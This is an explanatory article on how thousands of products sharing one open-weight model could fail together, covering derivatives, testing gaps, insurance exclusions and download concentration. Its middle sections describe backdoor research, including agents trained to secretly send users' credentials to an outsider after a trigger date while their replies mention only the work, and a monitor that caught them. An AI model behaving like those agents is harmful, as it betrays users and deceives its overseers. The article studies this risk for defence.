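# Simultaneous failure of many AI products built on one open-weight model

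## What does it mean for many products to share one open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Other organisations can copy the model to their own machines, adapt it and build products on it without having to tell the developer. According to the research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such models became much more capable and popular over the past year, and their benefits include wider distribution of power and easier safety research.

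Suppose that 10,000 products run on one open-weight model. One is a clinic's assistant, which looks up patients' records and drafts letters. Another is a coding agent that edits a software company's files and runs commands on its machines. A third answers customers at a bank's help desk. The three organisations have never dealt with one another, and a customer of all three would see nothing in common between them. But if the model's published file has an unnoticed defect, all 10,000 products start out with it. How much of the defect reaches customers depends on what happens to the file between its publication and its use in a product.

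### From one file to 10,000 products

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through many multiplications and additions, and returns a probability for each word fragment that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. Training sets the weights, not a programmer, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them as they would read code. Most publishers also withhold the training data and training code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" rather than "open source". The clinic therefore can't find out what the model was trained on by inspecting the weights.

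The published file is the base model. The clinic, the software company and the bank all download the same bytes, and each can confirm this with a checksum, a short code computed from the file. The checksum confirms only where the file came from, so an exact copy of a flawed file still passes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between authenticating a model's origin and establishing how it behaves in a particular deployment.

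Next, some builders change the weights. The clinic's supplier fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a few thousand medical letters, which slightly changes many of the numbers. The bank's supplier trains an adapter instead, which is cheaper. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the published ones and leaves them unchanged. The software company does neither. Other builders merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of two related models. A model produced by fine-tuning, adding an adapter or merging is called a derivative. All of these derivatives share a starting point, though each is adjusted differently.

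Models derived from an open-weight model can have derivatives too. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these family trees on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives across five generations. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's file. Five of those were fine-tunes and the rest were compressed copies. The other 128 derivatives all descended from just two of the fine-tunes. So the file that products have in common need not be the original developer's. A flaw introduced in the fine-tune with more descendants could spread through much of the family even though IBM's file didn't have it.

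Developers usually compress a model before putting it into service. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model of 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 35 at four bits, so it fits on cheaper hardware. The rounding involved changes every weight slightly, so two products that use different methods end up with slightly different weights. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) shows that quantisation can also change a model's behaviour. It doesn't reliably remove flaws either. In the tests in *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), planted flaws still worked more than nine times in ten after quantisation.

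So far the three products differ little. Most of the variety comes from what the builders put around the weights. Each product has system instructions, a text that the software places before every conversation ("you help the staff of a clinic", and perhaps today's date). It has tools, which are other programs that the model can call on. It also has its own data and its own users, who ask about prescriptions in one product and overdrafts in another. A deployment is one running product, including its weights, instructions, tools, data and users. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which it calls a model card rather than a system card because many different parties will create and maintain systems on top of the open-weight model.

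The system around a model largely determines how much harm a flaw in the model can do. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that security analysis should therefore treat the whole system as its unit. An agent without write permission cannot delete protected files, even if its weights lead it to try, and a model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send data anywhere by itself. If the same flaw appeared in all 10,000 products, the coding agent might destroy a code repository while the bank's help desk gave some strange answers.

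### Flaws that stay hidden

A latent flaw is a harmful disposition in the weights that ordinary use and testing have not revealed. It may be an accident of training. If someone planted it deliberately so that it appears only under a condition they chose, it is a backdoor. The trigger is the input or circumstance that makes a latent flaw appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one of the simplest examples, a public derivative of Meta's Llama 2 that is helpful and harmless unless the prompt begins with one fixed string. It then writes repeatedly that it hates the user.

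The flaw and the trigger are separate things, and each is inert without the other. Matsuoka puts this as a rule with two branches, which in simplified notation reads:

$$B(w, s) = \begin{cases} \text{harmful behaviour} & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ \text{normal behaviour} & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is what the system does next, $w$ is the weights, and $s$ is everything around them at that moment: the conversation, the environment (such as a retrieved document), stored memory, and the surrounding software with its tools and permissions. $T$ equals 1 when the trigger is present. In the running example, $w$ is nearly the same in every product, while $s$ differs. For the products to fail together, $T$ has to become 1 in many of them at about the same time despite those differences.

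Researchers have built a flaw in the laboratory that could plausibly make many products fail at once. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight agents to do software work correctly until the date in their system instructions reached a chosen year. After that, the agents still did the work but also ran a command that sent the user's credentials to an outsider, and their replies mentioned only the work. The poisoned agents ran the command on at least 99.6 per cent of requests with the trigger date and on 0.6 per cent or fewer of the rest. A trigger date arrives for all 10,000 operators at once, while other kinds of trigger would have to reach each product in some other way. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to early August 2026, found no publicly documented case in which someone had planted such a hidden condition and it had gone on to cause mass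 destruction.

DeepSeek-R1 is a real example of a published model with an accidental flaw. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only a remark about whom the code was for. Without the remark, 19 per cent of the programs had security holes. When the remark said the customer's industrial control system was in Tibet, a location that has no bearing on how to write the code, 27.2 per cent had severe ones. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, without the filters of DeepSeek's own app, so the effect must come from the model itself. Another language model scored the programs and was right about nine times in ten on a sample that a person also scored, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

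CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write bad code. The company guesses, and admits it is only guessing, that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something negative, and that this association affected unrelated work. The guess shows how a trigger could arise without anyone choosing it. Real flaws also need not switch fully on or off the way Matsuoka's rule does. The word "Tibet" made insecure code more likely, but most of the programs still had no severe vulnerabilities.

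### How a flawed model passes its tests

A test covers only some of the inputs a model could meet. If none of them contains the trigger, the tester sees only how the model behaves without it, and a better score is no evidence about how the model behaves when the trigger appears. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their poisoned models on 18 standard benchmarks. The larger of these models scored within a percentage point of the original on average. The smaller ones lost about six points, which a buyer might notice but might also attribute to the usual effects of fine-tuning.

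Adding more questions has limited benefit. Matsuoka points out that a trigger can be a combination of topics, a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation, and there are far too many possible triggers to test them all.

Some flaws have no special trigger and are just rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a model may give safe answers throughout a small trial and then produce dangerous ones across billions of requests. In the running example, suppose a flaw shows up in one request out of a million. A developer who sends 10,000 test prompts will miss it about 99 times in 100. If each of the 10,000 products handles 1,000 requests a day, the flaw will appear about ten times in the ten million daily requests. Those failures would be scattered across the day and the products, however, which is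 a different problem from all the products failing at once.

Testers may also examine a different version or setup from the one in use. A laboratory that tests the full-precision file has not tested the compressed copy that a clinic uses, and testing a model in a chat window reveals little about how the same weights behave with access to a bank's systems. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent thoroughly in the environment where it will work, because generic benchmarks are not enough.

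A hidden flaw can still be detected. Three other checks exposed the SilentCall agents. The most practical was a monitor that inspects each command before it runs and does not rely on the agent's reports about itself. The experiment used only one malicious command, so it does not show how well the monitor would catch others. People usually adopt a model because it scores well on benchmarks and has worked reliably for months, but a model with either kind of flaw can do both.

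### Who can see, change or stop the model

Many products also share hosted models. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, who can change it for all users at once. Hosted and open-weight models differ in who could act once products began to malfunction.

If the clinic, the software company and the bank all used the same hosted model, their requests would pass through one company's machines, and that company could in principle notice the same odd behavior in all three places. With open weights, each sees only its own logs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that generally nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally, and that researchers often struggle to find out where people use them.

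The power to change the model is just as dispersed. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside evaluators also found it encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. The repair for a small defect in DeepSeek's V3.1 spread more slowly. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user complained that the model kept inserting a stray Chinese character into file paths. DeepSeek (2025) announced a repaired version on 22 September and had it running in its own app and programming interface the same day. For everyone else, DeepSeek offered the repaired version as a second file to download. The Cursor user knew about it but could only write that they looked forward to the Cursor team adopting it.

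*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can revoke access or shut the whole system down. Developers who publish their weights effectively cannot shut down what others build with them, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). Hugging Face can take down the download page, but that doesn't affect copies already in use. In the running example, the clinic can stop its own assistant within minutes, but stopping every product would require each of the 10,000 operators to learn that there is a reason to switch theirs off.

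The contrast is less sharp in practice. Many companies rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, which then has all three powers over its own customers' share of the traffic. Central control also has a drawback. The bad GPT-4o update reached its users because one company could change the model for everybody, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same until its operator replaces it. Open weights also let outsiders look for flaws, as CrowdStrike did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this makes discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

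Thousands of separately run products built on one published model could all contain the same flaw, undetected by ordinary use and testing. If many of them met a condition that triggers the flaw at about the same time, they would fail within hours of one another, before their operators could trace the problem to the shared weights, warn each other, and repair or switch off their copies.

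## How does a simultaneous failure differ from many isolated ones?

A failure is simultaneous when a shared flaw brings down many deployments before anyone could have stepped in to save the later ones. This happens when the activation window is shorter than the response time. The activation window runs from the first deployment's failure to the last one's. The response time is how long people need to notice a failure, trace it to the shared weights, warn the other operators, and repair or switch off their products.

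Suppose the failures come at a steady pace over a window $W$, and the response takes effect at a time $R$ after the first of them. The share of products that fail before help arrives is then

$$\text{share lost} = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{W}\right)$$

If operators take two weeks to respond to a flaw that would make 10,000 products fail at an even rate over a year, about 380 fail before the rest are fixed or stopped. If all 10,000 fail within six hours, the response can only limit how long the damage lasts. Cutting the response time from two weeks to one would spare about 190 products in the slow case and none in the fast one.

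Whether a failure is simultaneous depends on the responders as well as the flaw. The same trigger could cause a simultaneous failure among 10,000 operators who don't know of one another, but a containable one among the customers of a single hosting firm that can switch off all their products. One forgotten product that fails months after the others would greatly lengthen the window, so it makes sense to measure the window over most of the failures and leave out the latest ones.

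### Four cases that test the definition

Start with one misconfigured product. The clinic's supplier accidentally gives its assistant permission to delete patients' records, and one day the assistant deletes some. That is serious for the clinic, but the bank and the software company don't have the setting, and the weights have nothing to do with it. Even if thousands of suppliers made unrelated slips of this kind in the same year, the failures would be isolated ones. (If they had all copied the setting from one template, the template would be a shared flaw, though not one in the weights.)

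Suppose a criminal finds a phrase that makes the model reveal its users' data, and tries it on one product after another for a year. Every victim has the same flaw, so this is a common-cause failure, the reliability engineer's term for several components failing because of one shared event or defect. If operators can respond in two weeks, the failures aren't simultaneous, because most operators will have had a warning. But if the thefts leave no trace, the response time is longer than a year, and the failures count as simultaneous under the definition. That seems right even though they were spread over a year, because the earlier thefts did nothing to help later victims.

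The activation window may also be shorter than a year. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re of the time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and its exploitation. That time fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026. Those figures are for ordinary software, and flaws in weights may behave differently. Still, a public warning to 10,000 operators would also reach attackers, and could itself trigger a short activation window.

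The third case is an outage of a hosted model. Thousands of products stop in the same second and their operators can do nothing about it, so the window is short enough, but the fault is in the servers, not the weights. The failure is also milder, because the products stop working instead of doing the wrong thing. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, separates these as loss of availability and loss of integrity, and puts the poisoning of a widely used model under integrity. Its example of a lost model is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the US government forced offline three days after its release in June 2026 and which returned on 1 July. Everyone who depended on Fable 5 knew at once that it was gone, whereas an operator may not notice when a product loses its integrity, because the product keeps running. An outage is therefore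 a common-cause failure but not a simultaneous failure in the sense used here, and it would not affect copies of an open-weight model on their operators' own machines.

In the last case, a woman applies for forty jobs, and all forty employers reject her because they screen applicants with the same model, which misreads something in her history. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe such applicants as "locked out of the market". It is better to treat this case as a shared error than as a simultaneous failure. The timing alone could fit a simultaneous failure, since nobody could have noticed in time if she sent every application in one week. But each product went on handling everyone else's application as usual, and no employer would switch its product off over one rejection. The forty mistakes have an input in common and could just as well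 have happened months apart. A shared error becomes a simultaneous failure when the input that causes it reaches many products at about the same time and makes them do real harm.

### From worms to job applicants

The worry that identical systems fail together is older than language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate they cite made up 94 per cent of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002. They called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farmer who plants a single crop. A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one defect or attack affects most of them. Geer and colleagues attributed the rapid spread of two computer worms of the time, Nimda and Slammer, to this uniformity. Nearly all machines had the same vulnerabilities, so an attack that worked on one would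 probably work on the next.

Geer and colleagues' most useful distinction is between redundancy and diversity. A second generator protects a hospital if the first breaks down by chance, but not if both have the same faulty valve and the cold jams both. Likewise, they argue, spare computers protect against random faults, but only computers of a different kind protect against an attack that can reach all the identical ones. A second assistant built on the same weights would therefore be a poor backup for the clinic's first.

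A worm spreads from each infected machine to others, so an operator can stop the spread by disconnecting the network. Disconnecting the network would not stop a failure caused by a trigger date in the weights, because every copy of the model already contains the date.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, was not neutral, as it had already warned against Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case. People also disagreed over whether software monocultures existed at all. Geer replied in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that monocultures in nature survive only with ever more energy and fertiliser. Microsoft later moved some way towards the idea. In March 2006 it announced that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*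 (2006). Copies of one product can therefore still differ in ways that could stop a single attack from working on all of them. Fine-tuning might accidentally create similar differences between copies of an open-weight model, if it changes the parts of the model where the flaw is.

Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the word "monoculture" to hiring and lending. They begin with the same worry about sudden shocks, but they prove that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when no shock occurs.

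In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which makes smaller errors than the firm does. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the best person left on its list. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, so the second firm has to take the algorithm's number two, and any mistake in the list affects both hires. A second firm with its own ranking assesses the remaining candidates independently. They compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which can hire its top two candidates today, or hire one today and rank the others afresh tomorrow. Under a fairly natural condition on how rankings go wrong, the committee does better by ranking them again.

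The proof gradually raises the algorithm's accuracy. When the algorithm is only as good as a human, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own ranking. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. Somewhere between the two is a tipping point at which the firm doesn't mind which it uses, and there

$$W_{AA} = U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH} = W_{HH}$$

Here $A$ stands for the algorithm and $H$ for a human ranking. $W$ is the combined value of the two hires. $U$ with one letter is the expected value of the first hire, and $U$ with two letters is that of the second. The first letter shows what the first firm used, and the second letter shows what the second firm used. The equality in the middle is the tipping point. The inequality holds because a rival with a poorer ranking leaves better candidates for the other firm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate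 than at the tipping point, each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The loss here is in the average quality of decisions, and it occurs without any malfunction or attack, whereas Geer and colleagues feared a rare disaster. The theorem also assumes that firms compete for the same people. A clinic's assistant and a coding agent don't compete, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to do worse by sharing a model, let alone to fail together.

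*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) defines a conjunctive error as one in which all $k$ models get the same input wrong. If each model learned from its own independent data and has a chance $q$ of getting that input wrong, the chance of a conjunctive error is $q^k$. For example, if five lenders use such models and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging an applicant, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000. If the lenders use copies of one model, the chance is 10 per cent, because every copy makes the same mistake.

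When a model errs because of unlucky random choices during training, retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce models that err in different places. Other errors come from the data. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from the shared data. All $k$ models may reject people in this group, and retraining on the same data won't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, only more data can reduce the chance of this kind of joint error.

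Their results concern models that give yes-or-no answers, so they are only a guide to language models. But products built on one open-weight model share more than training data. They start from the same finished file, which reflects the same random choices made in training. This puts them near the "five copies" end of the scale unless later changes make them differ. Bommasani and colleagues have tested how far systems with shared parts fail the same people. Conjunctive error also doesn't measure timing. Forty models that are all wrong about an input may not receive it for years, or may all receive it on the same morning.

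### The same average with a much worse bad year

Shared risk can leave the average number of failures unchanged while making the worst year far worse. The beta-factor model, a simple tool from reliability engineering, illustrates this by splitting each component's chance of failing into a private part, which is independent of the other components, and a shared part, which makes all of them fail together. Beta ($\beta$) is the shared part as a fraction of the total chance.

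Take 10,000 products, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the average is 10 a year and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 3.2$$

If 10,000 products each had a 0.001 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, most years would have between 7 and 13 failures. A year with 30 or more would occur about once in four million years. The chance of all 10,000 failing in the same year would be 0.001 to the power of 10,000, or a decimal point followed by about 30,000 zeros and then a 1.

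If a tenth of the risk is shared instead, each product has a 0.09 per cent chance each year of failing on its own, and there is a 0.01 per cent (one in 10,000) chance each year of an event that makes every product fail. The separate failures average 9 a year across the 10,000 products, and the shared event adds $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$, so the average is still 10. But the shared event also adds about $0.0001 \times 10{,}000^2 = 10{,}000$ to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation rises to about 100.

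| Share of the risk in common ($\beta$) | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance a year that all fail | Varies like this many independent products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | effectively nil | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | 1 in 100,000 | about 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

Even if only one part in a hundred of the risk is shared, the standard deviation is ten times as large as it is for independent products. Past records would rarely reveal this. If a tenth of the risk is shared, an average of 9 products fail in a year without the shared event, instead of 10, so they look slightly safer than independent ones. The chance that twenty years of records would include the shared event is only about one in 500.

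The last column of the table comes from a short formula. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two products' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. When $N$ products all have the same pairwise correlation, the variance of the fraction that fails is $1 + (N-1)r$ times what it would be for independent products. The group therefore varies as much as a smaller group of

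$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

independent ones. In the example, $r$ comes to almost exactly 0.1, the same as $\beta$, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 10. It would still be about 10 with 100,000 products, since for large $N$ the formula approaches $1/r$. Adding products built on the same weights does next to nothing to steady the total.

The model is crude. Its shared event takes out every product, whereas a real flaw would spare those whose builders had trained it away and those that never met the trigger. The correlation also doesn't determine how large or how frequent the disaster is. If a shared event came once in 400 years and took out a fifth of the products, with enough private risk to keep the average at 10, the correlation and standard deviation would be practically the same as before. But the disaster would be 2,000 failures every 400 years instead of 10,000 failures every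 10,000 years, which would require quite different planning.

$\beta$ is also hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and generators from long records of breakdowns, but no such record exists for language models. Finally, the failure model treats the shared event as random. If a backdoor has a trigger date, the date is fixed and the uncertainty is about whether anyone planted the backdoor, so the risk isn't one in 10,000 every year.

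### Why insurers care about the bad year

An insurer can cover the failures it expects by charging each client a little more than the average loss and relying on the losses of thousands of clients to even out. In the example, money set aside for 30 failures would last for millions of years if the products failed independently. If a tenth of the risk were shared, the first shared event would ruin the insurer, and signing up more clients with the same model wouldn't help.

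People in the insurance industry made this argument publicly in late 2025. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) wrote that AI losses are more correlated than traditional ones, can spread quickly across clients and may hit many types of insurance at once. They rated generative AI on nine standard criteria of insurability and found that it failed three, including maximum possible loss, though they note that such ratings are subjective. They add that insurers have particular trouble verifying safety measures in open-source models, because third parties can modify them. In November, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

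By then, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, which relays a Financial Times report of 23 November. WR Berkley wanted to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes model wording that many American insurers use, released three standard AI exclusions. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes from a company's general liability policy any cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for the personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products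 and finished work. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests for AI exclusions by April, and that more than 60 insurers filed for them in 2026. In July ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer adds it to a policy, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. *A-Eye” On Coverage* (Childress, 2026), a lawyer's April guide for policyholders, points out that the ISO form is optional and that many traditional policies still cover losses from AI. But the trend toward exclusions is fairly clear. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that they were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, the latter of which cover professional mistakes. A month earlier, John Doyle, the head of the broker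 Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

None of this is good evidence that a simultaneous failure is likely. The ISO forms exclude a single chatbot's error as well as 10,000 simultaneous ones, so fear of correlated losses can't be the whole reason for them. Insurers also face a surge of lawsuits and have few past claims on which to base prices. American cases over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to a count that CSIS cites. Some insurers may want to sell AI cover separately, as they came to do with cyber insurance. Still, insurers repeatedly mention correlation when they explain their position. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns customers that AI raises "severity, correlation and uncertainty",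 and lists dependence on outside model providers among the causes.

Even within a single company, a failure could spread faster than people can respond. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how an AI system could repeat one mistake across a company's entire customer base before anyone notices.

If private insurers can't cover such losses, governments might have to. CSIS compares them to losses from terrorism and nuclear accidents, for which the United States already backs private insurers, and recommends a similar federal backstop for AI. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known locations, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Laux and colleagues add that an outside scan can show that a company uses a particular hosted model but can't easily show what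 the company uses it for. If the model is downloaded, an insurer may not even find out that two of its clients use the same one.

### Five factors that decide the size

The beta-factor model puts the whole shared risk into one number, but for a real open-weight model it helps to split that risk into five factors. How bad a simultaneous failure would be depends on how many products run on the weights and what share of them still have the flaw after any changes their builders made to the model. It also depends on what share of the flawed products meet the trigger within the activation window, and what share of those have the authority to do serious harm, such as permission to delete files or move money. The last factor is the chance that nobody notices the flaw before the trigger arrives.

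The first four multiply to give a number of harmful failures. With invented inputs, chosen only to show the arithmetic:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 180$$

Of the 10,000 products, 6,000 still have the flaw. The trigger reaches 1,800 of these before they are stopped, and 180 of those can do serious harm. The other 1,620 also misbehave but can do little damage. The 180 would be halved by halving the number of products, the share that have the flaw, the share of those that the trigger reaches, or the share of those that can do serious harm. A developer who halves the share that inherit the flaw therefore does as much good as an operator who halves the share with dangerous permissions, provided each does so across the whole population. A fast response reduces the harm only if it stops some products before they meet the trigger.

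The fifth factor, unlike the earlier ones, makes the disaster less likely but not smaller. Suppose a flaw has a one in five chance of staying unnoticed until the trigger arrives. Multiplying 180 by 0.2 gives the correct average, 36 products, but that average is misleading as a forecast. In four cases out of five, someone finds the flaw and operators have a chance to act on the warning. In the remaining case, all 180 products do serious harm within hours of one another.

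The shares may also depend on each other, in which case multiplying typical values can give the wrong result. The backdoored agents in SilentCall reacted to a date in their system instructions. If coding agents are more likely than other products to have the date there, and also more likely to have permission to run commands, more than a tenth of the products that meet the trigger will be dangerous. If that share is three-tenths, the estimate rises from 180 harmful failures to 540. If the operators of powerful agents are the ones who check every command before it runs, the number could instead be well below 180.

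## How many products run on the same weights?

The figure of 10,000 products in the running example is invented, and it is hard to replace with a measured one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and together affect billions of users. They call this a single point of failure because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it and harm several sectors at once.

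They don't say how many applications depend on any one model. They cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper on hiring, among other works, for the spread of faults, but that paper has no user counts. The claim also covers hosted and open-weight models together. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models have 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. If that is roughly right, most of the dependence is on hosted models. The remaining fifth could include many products, but the general claim doesn't show that they run on the same few sets of weights.

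### Counting downloads

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, have unusually good data on open weights. They used the company's internal record of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Raw download counts overstate how much some models are used. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads an old model called OPT-125M for its own software tests, though hardly anyone otherwise uses that model. So they counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads.

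Most of the market-share results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic processes come to account for most of a model's downloads as it ages. This makes sense for measuring popularity, but less sense for counting products. It would exclude, for example, a clinic's assistant that runs on a two-year-old model and downloads the file again whenever a server restarts.

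To measure concentration they borrowed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from economics. If $s_i$ is model $i$'s share of downloads, the index is

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the chance that two downloads picked at random are of the same model. It equals 1 when one model has every download and is close to 0 when many models each have a small share. Longpre and colleagues calculated it for models, developers and countries, along with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

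Downloads were highly concentrated until late 2022, with Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounting for 40 to 60 per cent. Concentration then fell steeply as hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20 per cent of downloads to more than 50. In 2025 concentration started to rise again, mainly because of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which together had 14 per cent of downloads in the most recent year.

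Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded, with 2.8 per cent of downloads. The tenth most downloaded had 0.8 per cent. Even if every lower-ranked model had been as popular as the tenth, $H$, the chance that two random downloads were of the same model, would have been less than 0.01.

That probably understates how much products like the clinic's assistant have in common. The top ten include image and video generators, which can't draft letters. In a hand-labelled sample of the most popular models, text generators had about a fifth of the downloads in 2025. If the proportion is the same for the newer models, R1 had roughly 14 per cent of text-generator downloads. Its 2.8 per cent also leaves out copies that other people converted and uploaded under their own names.

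There are many of those copies. lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently, had 16.4 per cent of downloads in the same year. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 per cent and Qwen's had 4.6. The largest share of downloads is therefore 2.8 per cent for a single file and 16.4 per cent for a single account. The account's share can matter for safety too, since a mistake in lmstudio-community's conversion process could put the same defect into models from rival developers that have no weights in common.

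### Families and checkpoints

A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, such as a particular size and version of Qwen. A family is everything a developer releases under one name, plus the derivatives. The large numbers in the news are nearly always for families.

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models in its August 2026 report, according to Constellation Research. That is 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's models (so about 58,000) and 4.7 times the number for Llama (so about 32,000). Google's models had 82,506. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

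Alibaba's own numbers are higher. It told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. An article from CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives both derivative counts and says the lower one covers Hugging Face "alone", so some of the difference may come from other sites. The download figure is harder to take at face value because it is larger than the total that Longpre and colleagues counted for every model on Hugging Face over five years. Use of open models has grown since then, but a good part of the 3 billion is probably repeat downloads of the kind they excluded.

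A derivative isn't a product either, and most models on Hugging Face get little use. The million or so models that Longpre and colleagues excluded accounted for only 2.4 per cent of all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives a newer and more lopsided figure, with 1.5 per cent of repositories receiving 99.2 per cent of downloads, but it is a machine-drafted summary of the August report.

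Each family's derivatives are divided among its versions. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, so an even split of the 151,448 derivatives would give each about 330, though the real split is surely very uneven. Among 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tune of it, and 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. The average fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings, which is possible only if a few models have thousands of fine-tunes each.

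In their counts, only 40,922 fine-tunes, about one in five, have a recorded grandparent. The rest were made directly from a model at the top of its tree, so the many-layered Granite tree is not typical. Usually only one round of fine-tuning separates a popular base model from a derivative, though a flaw in the base model may not survive that round.

Laufer and colleagues could include only the relationships that developers had logged on Hugging Face. They also treated each size of a model as the start of its own tree, so the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters count as unrelated. Each tree therefore corresponds more closely to a single checkpoint than to what people usually call a model family.

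Tracing a product back to its tree can also be difficult. A derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Bengio and colleagues report that researchers are working on ways to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself. For now, an operator using a third-generation derivative may not know which warning applies to it.

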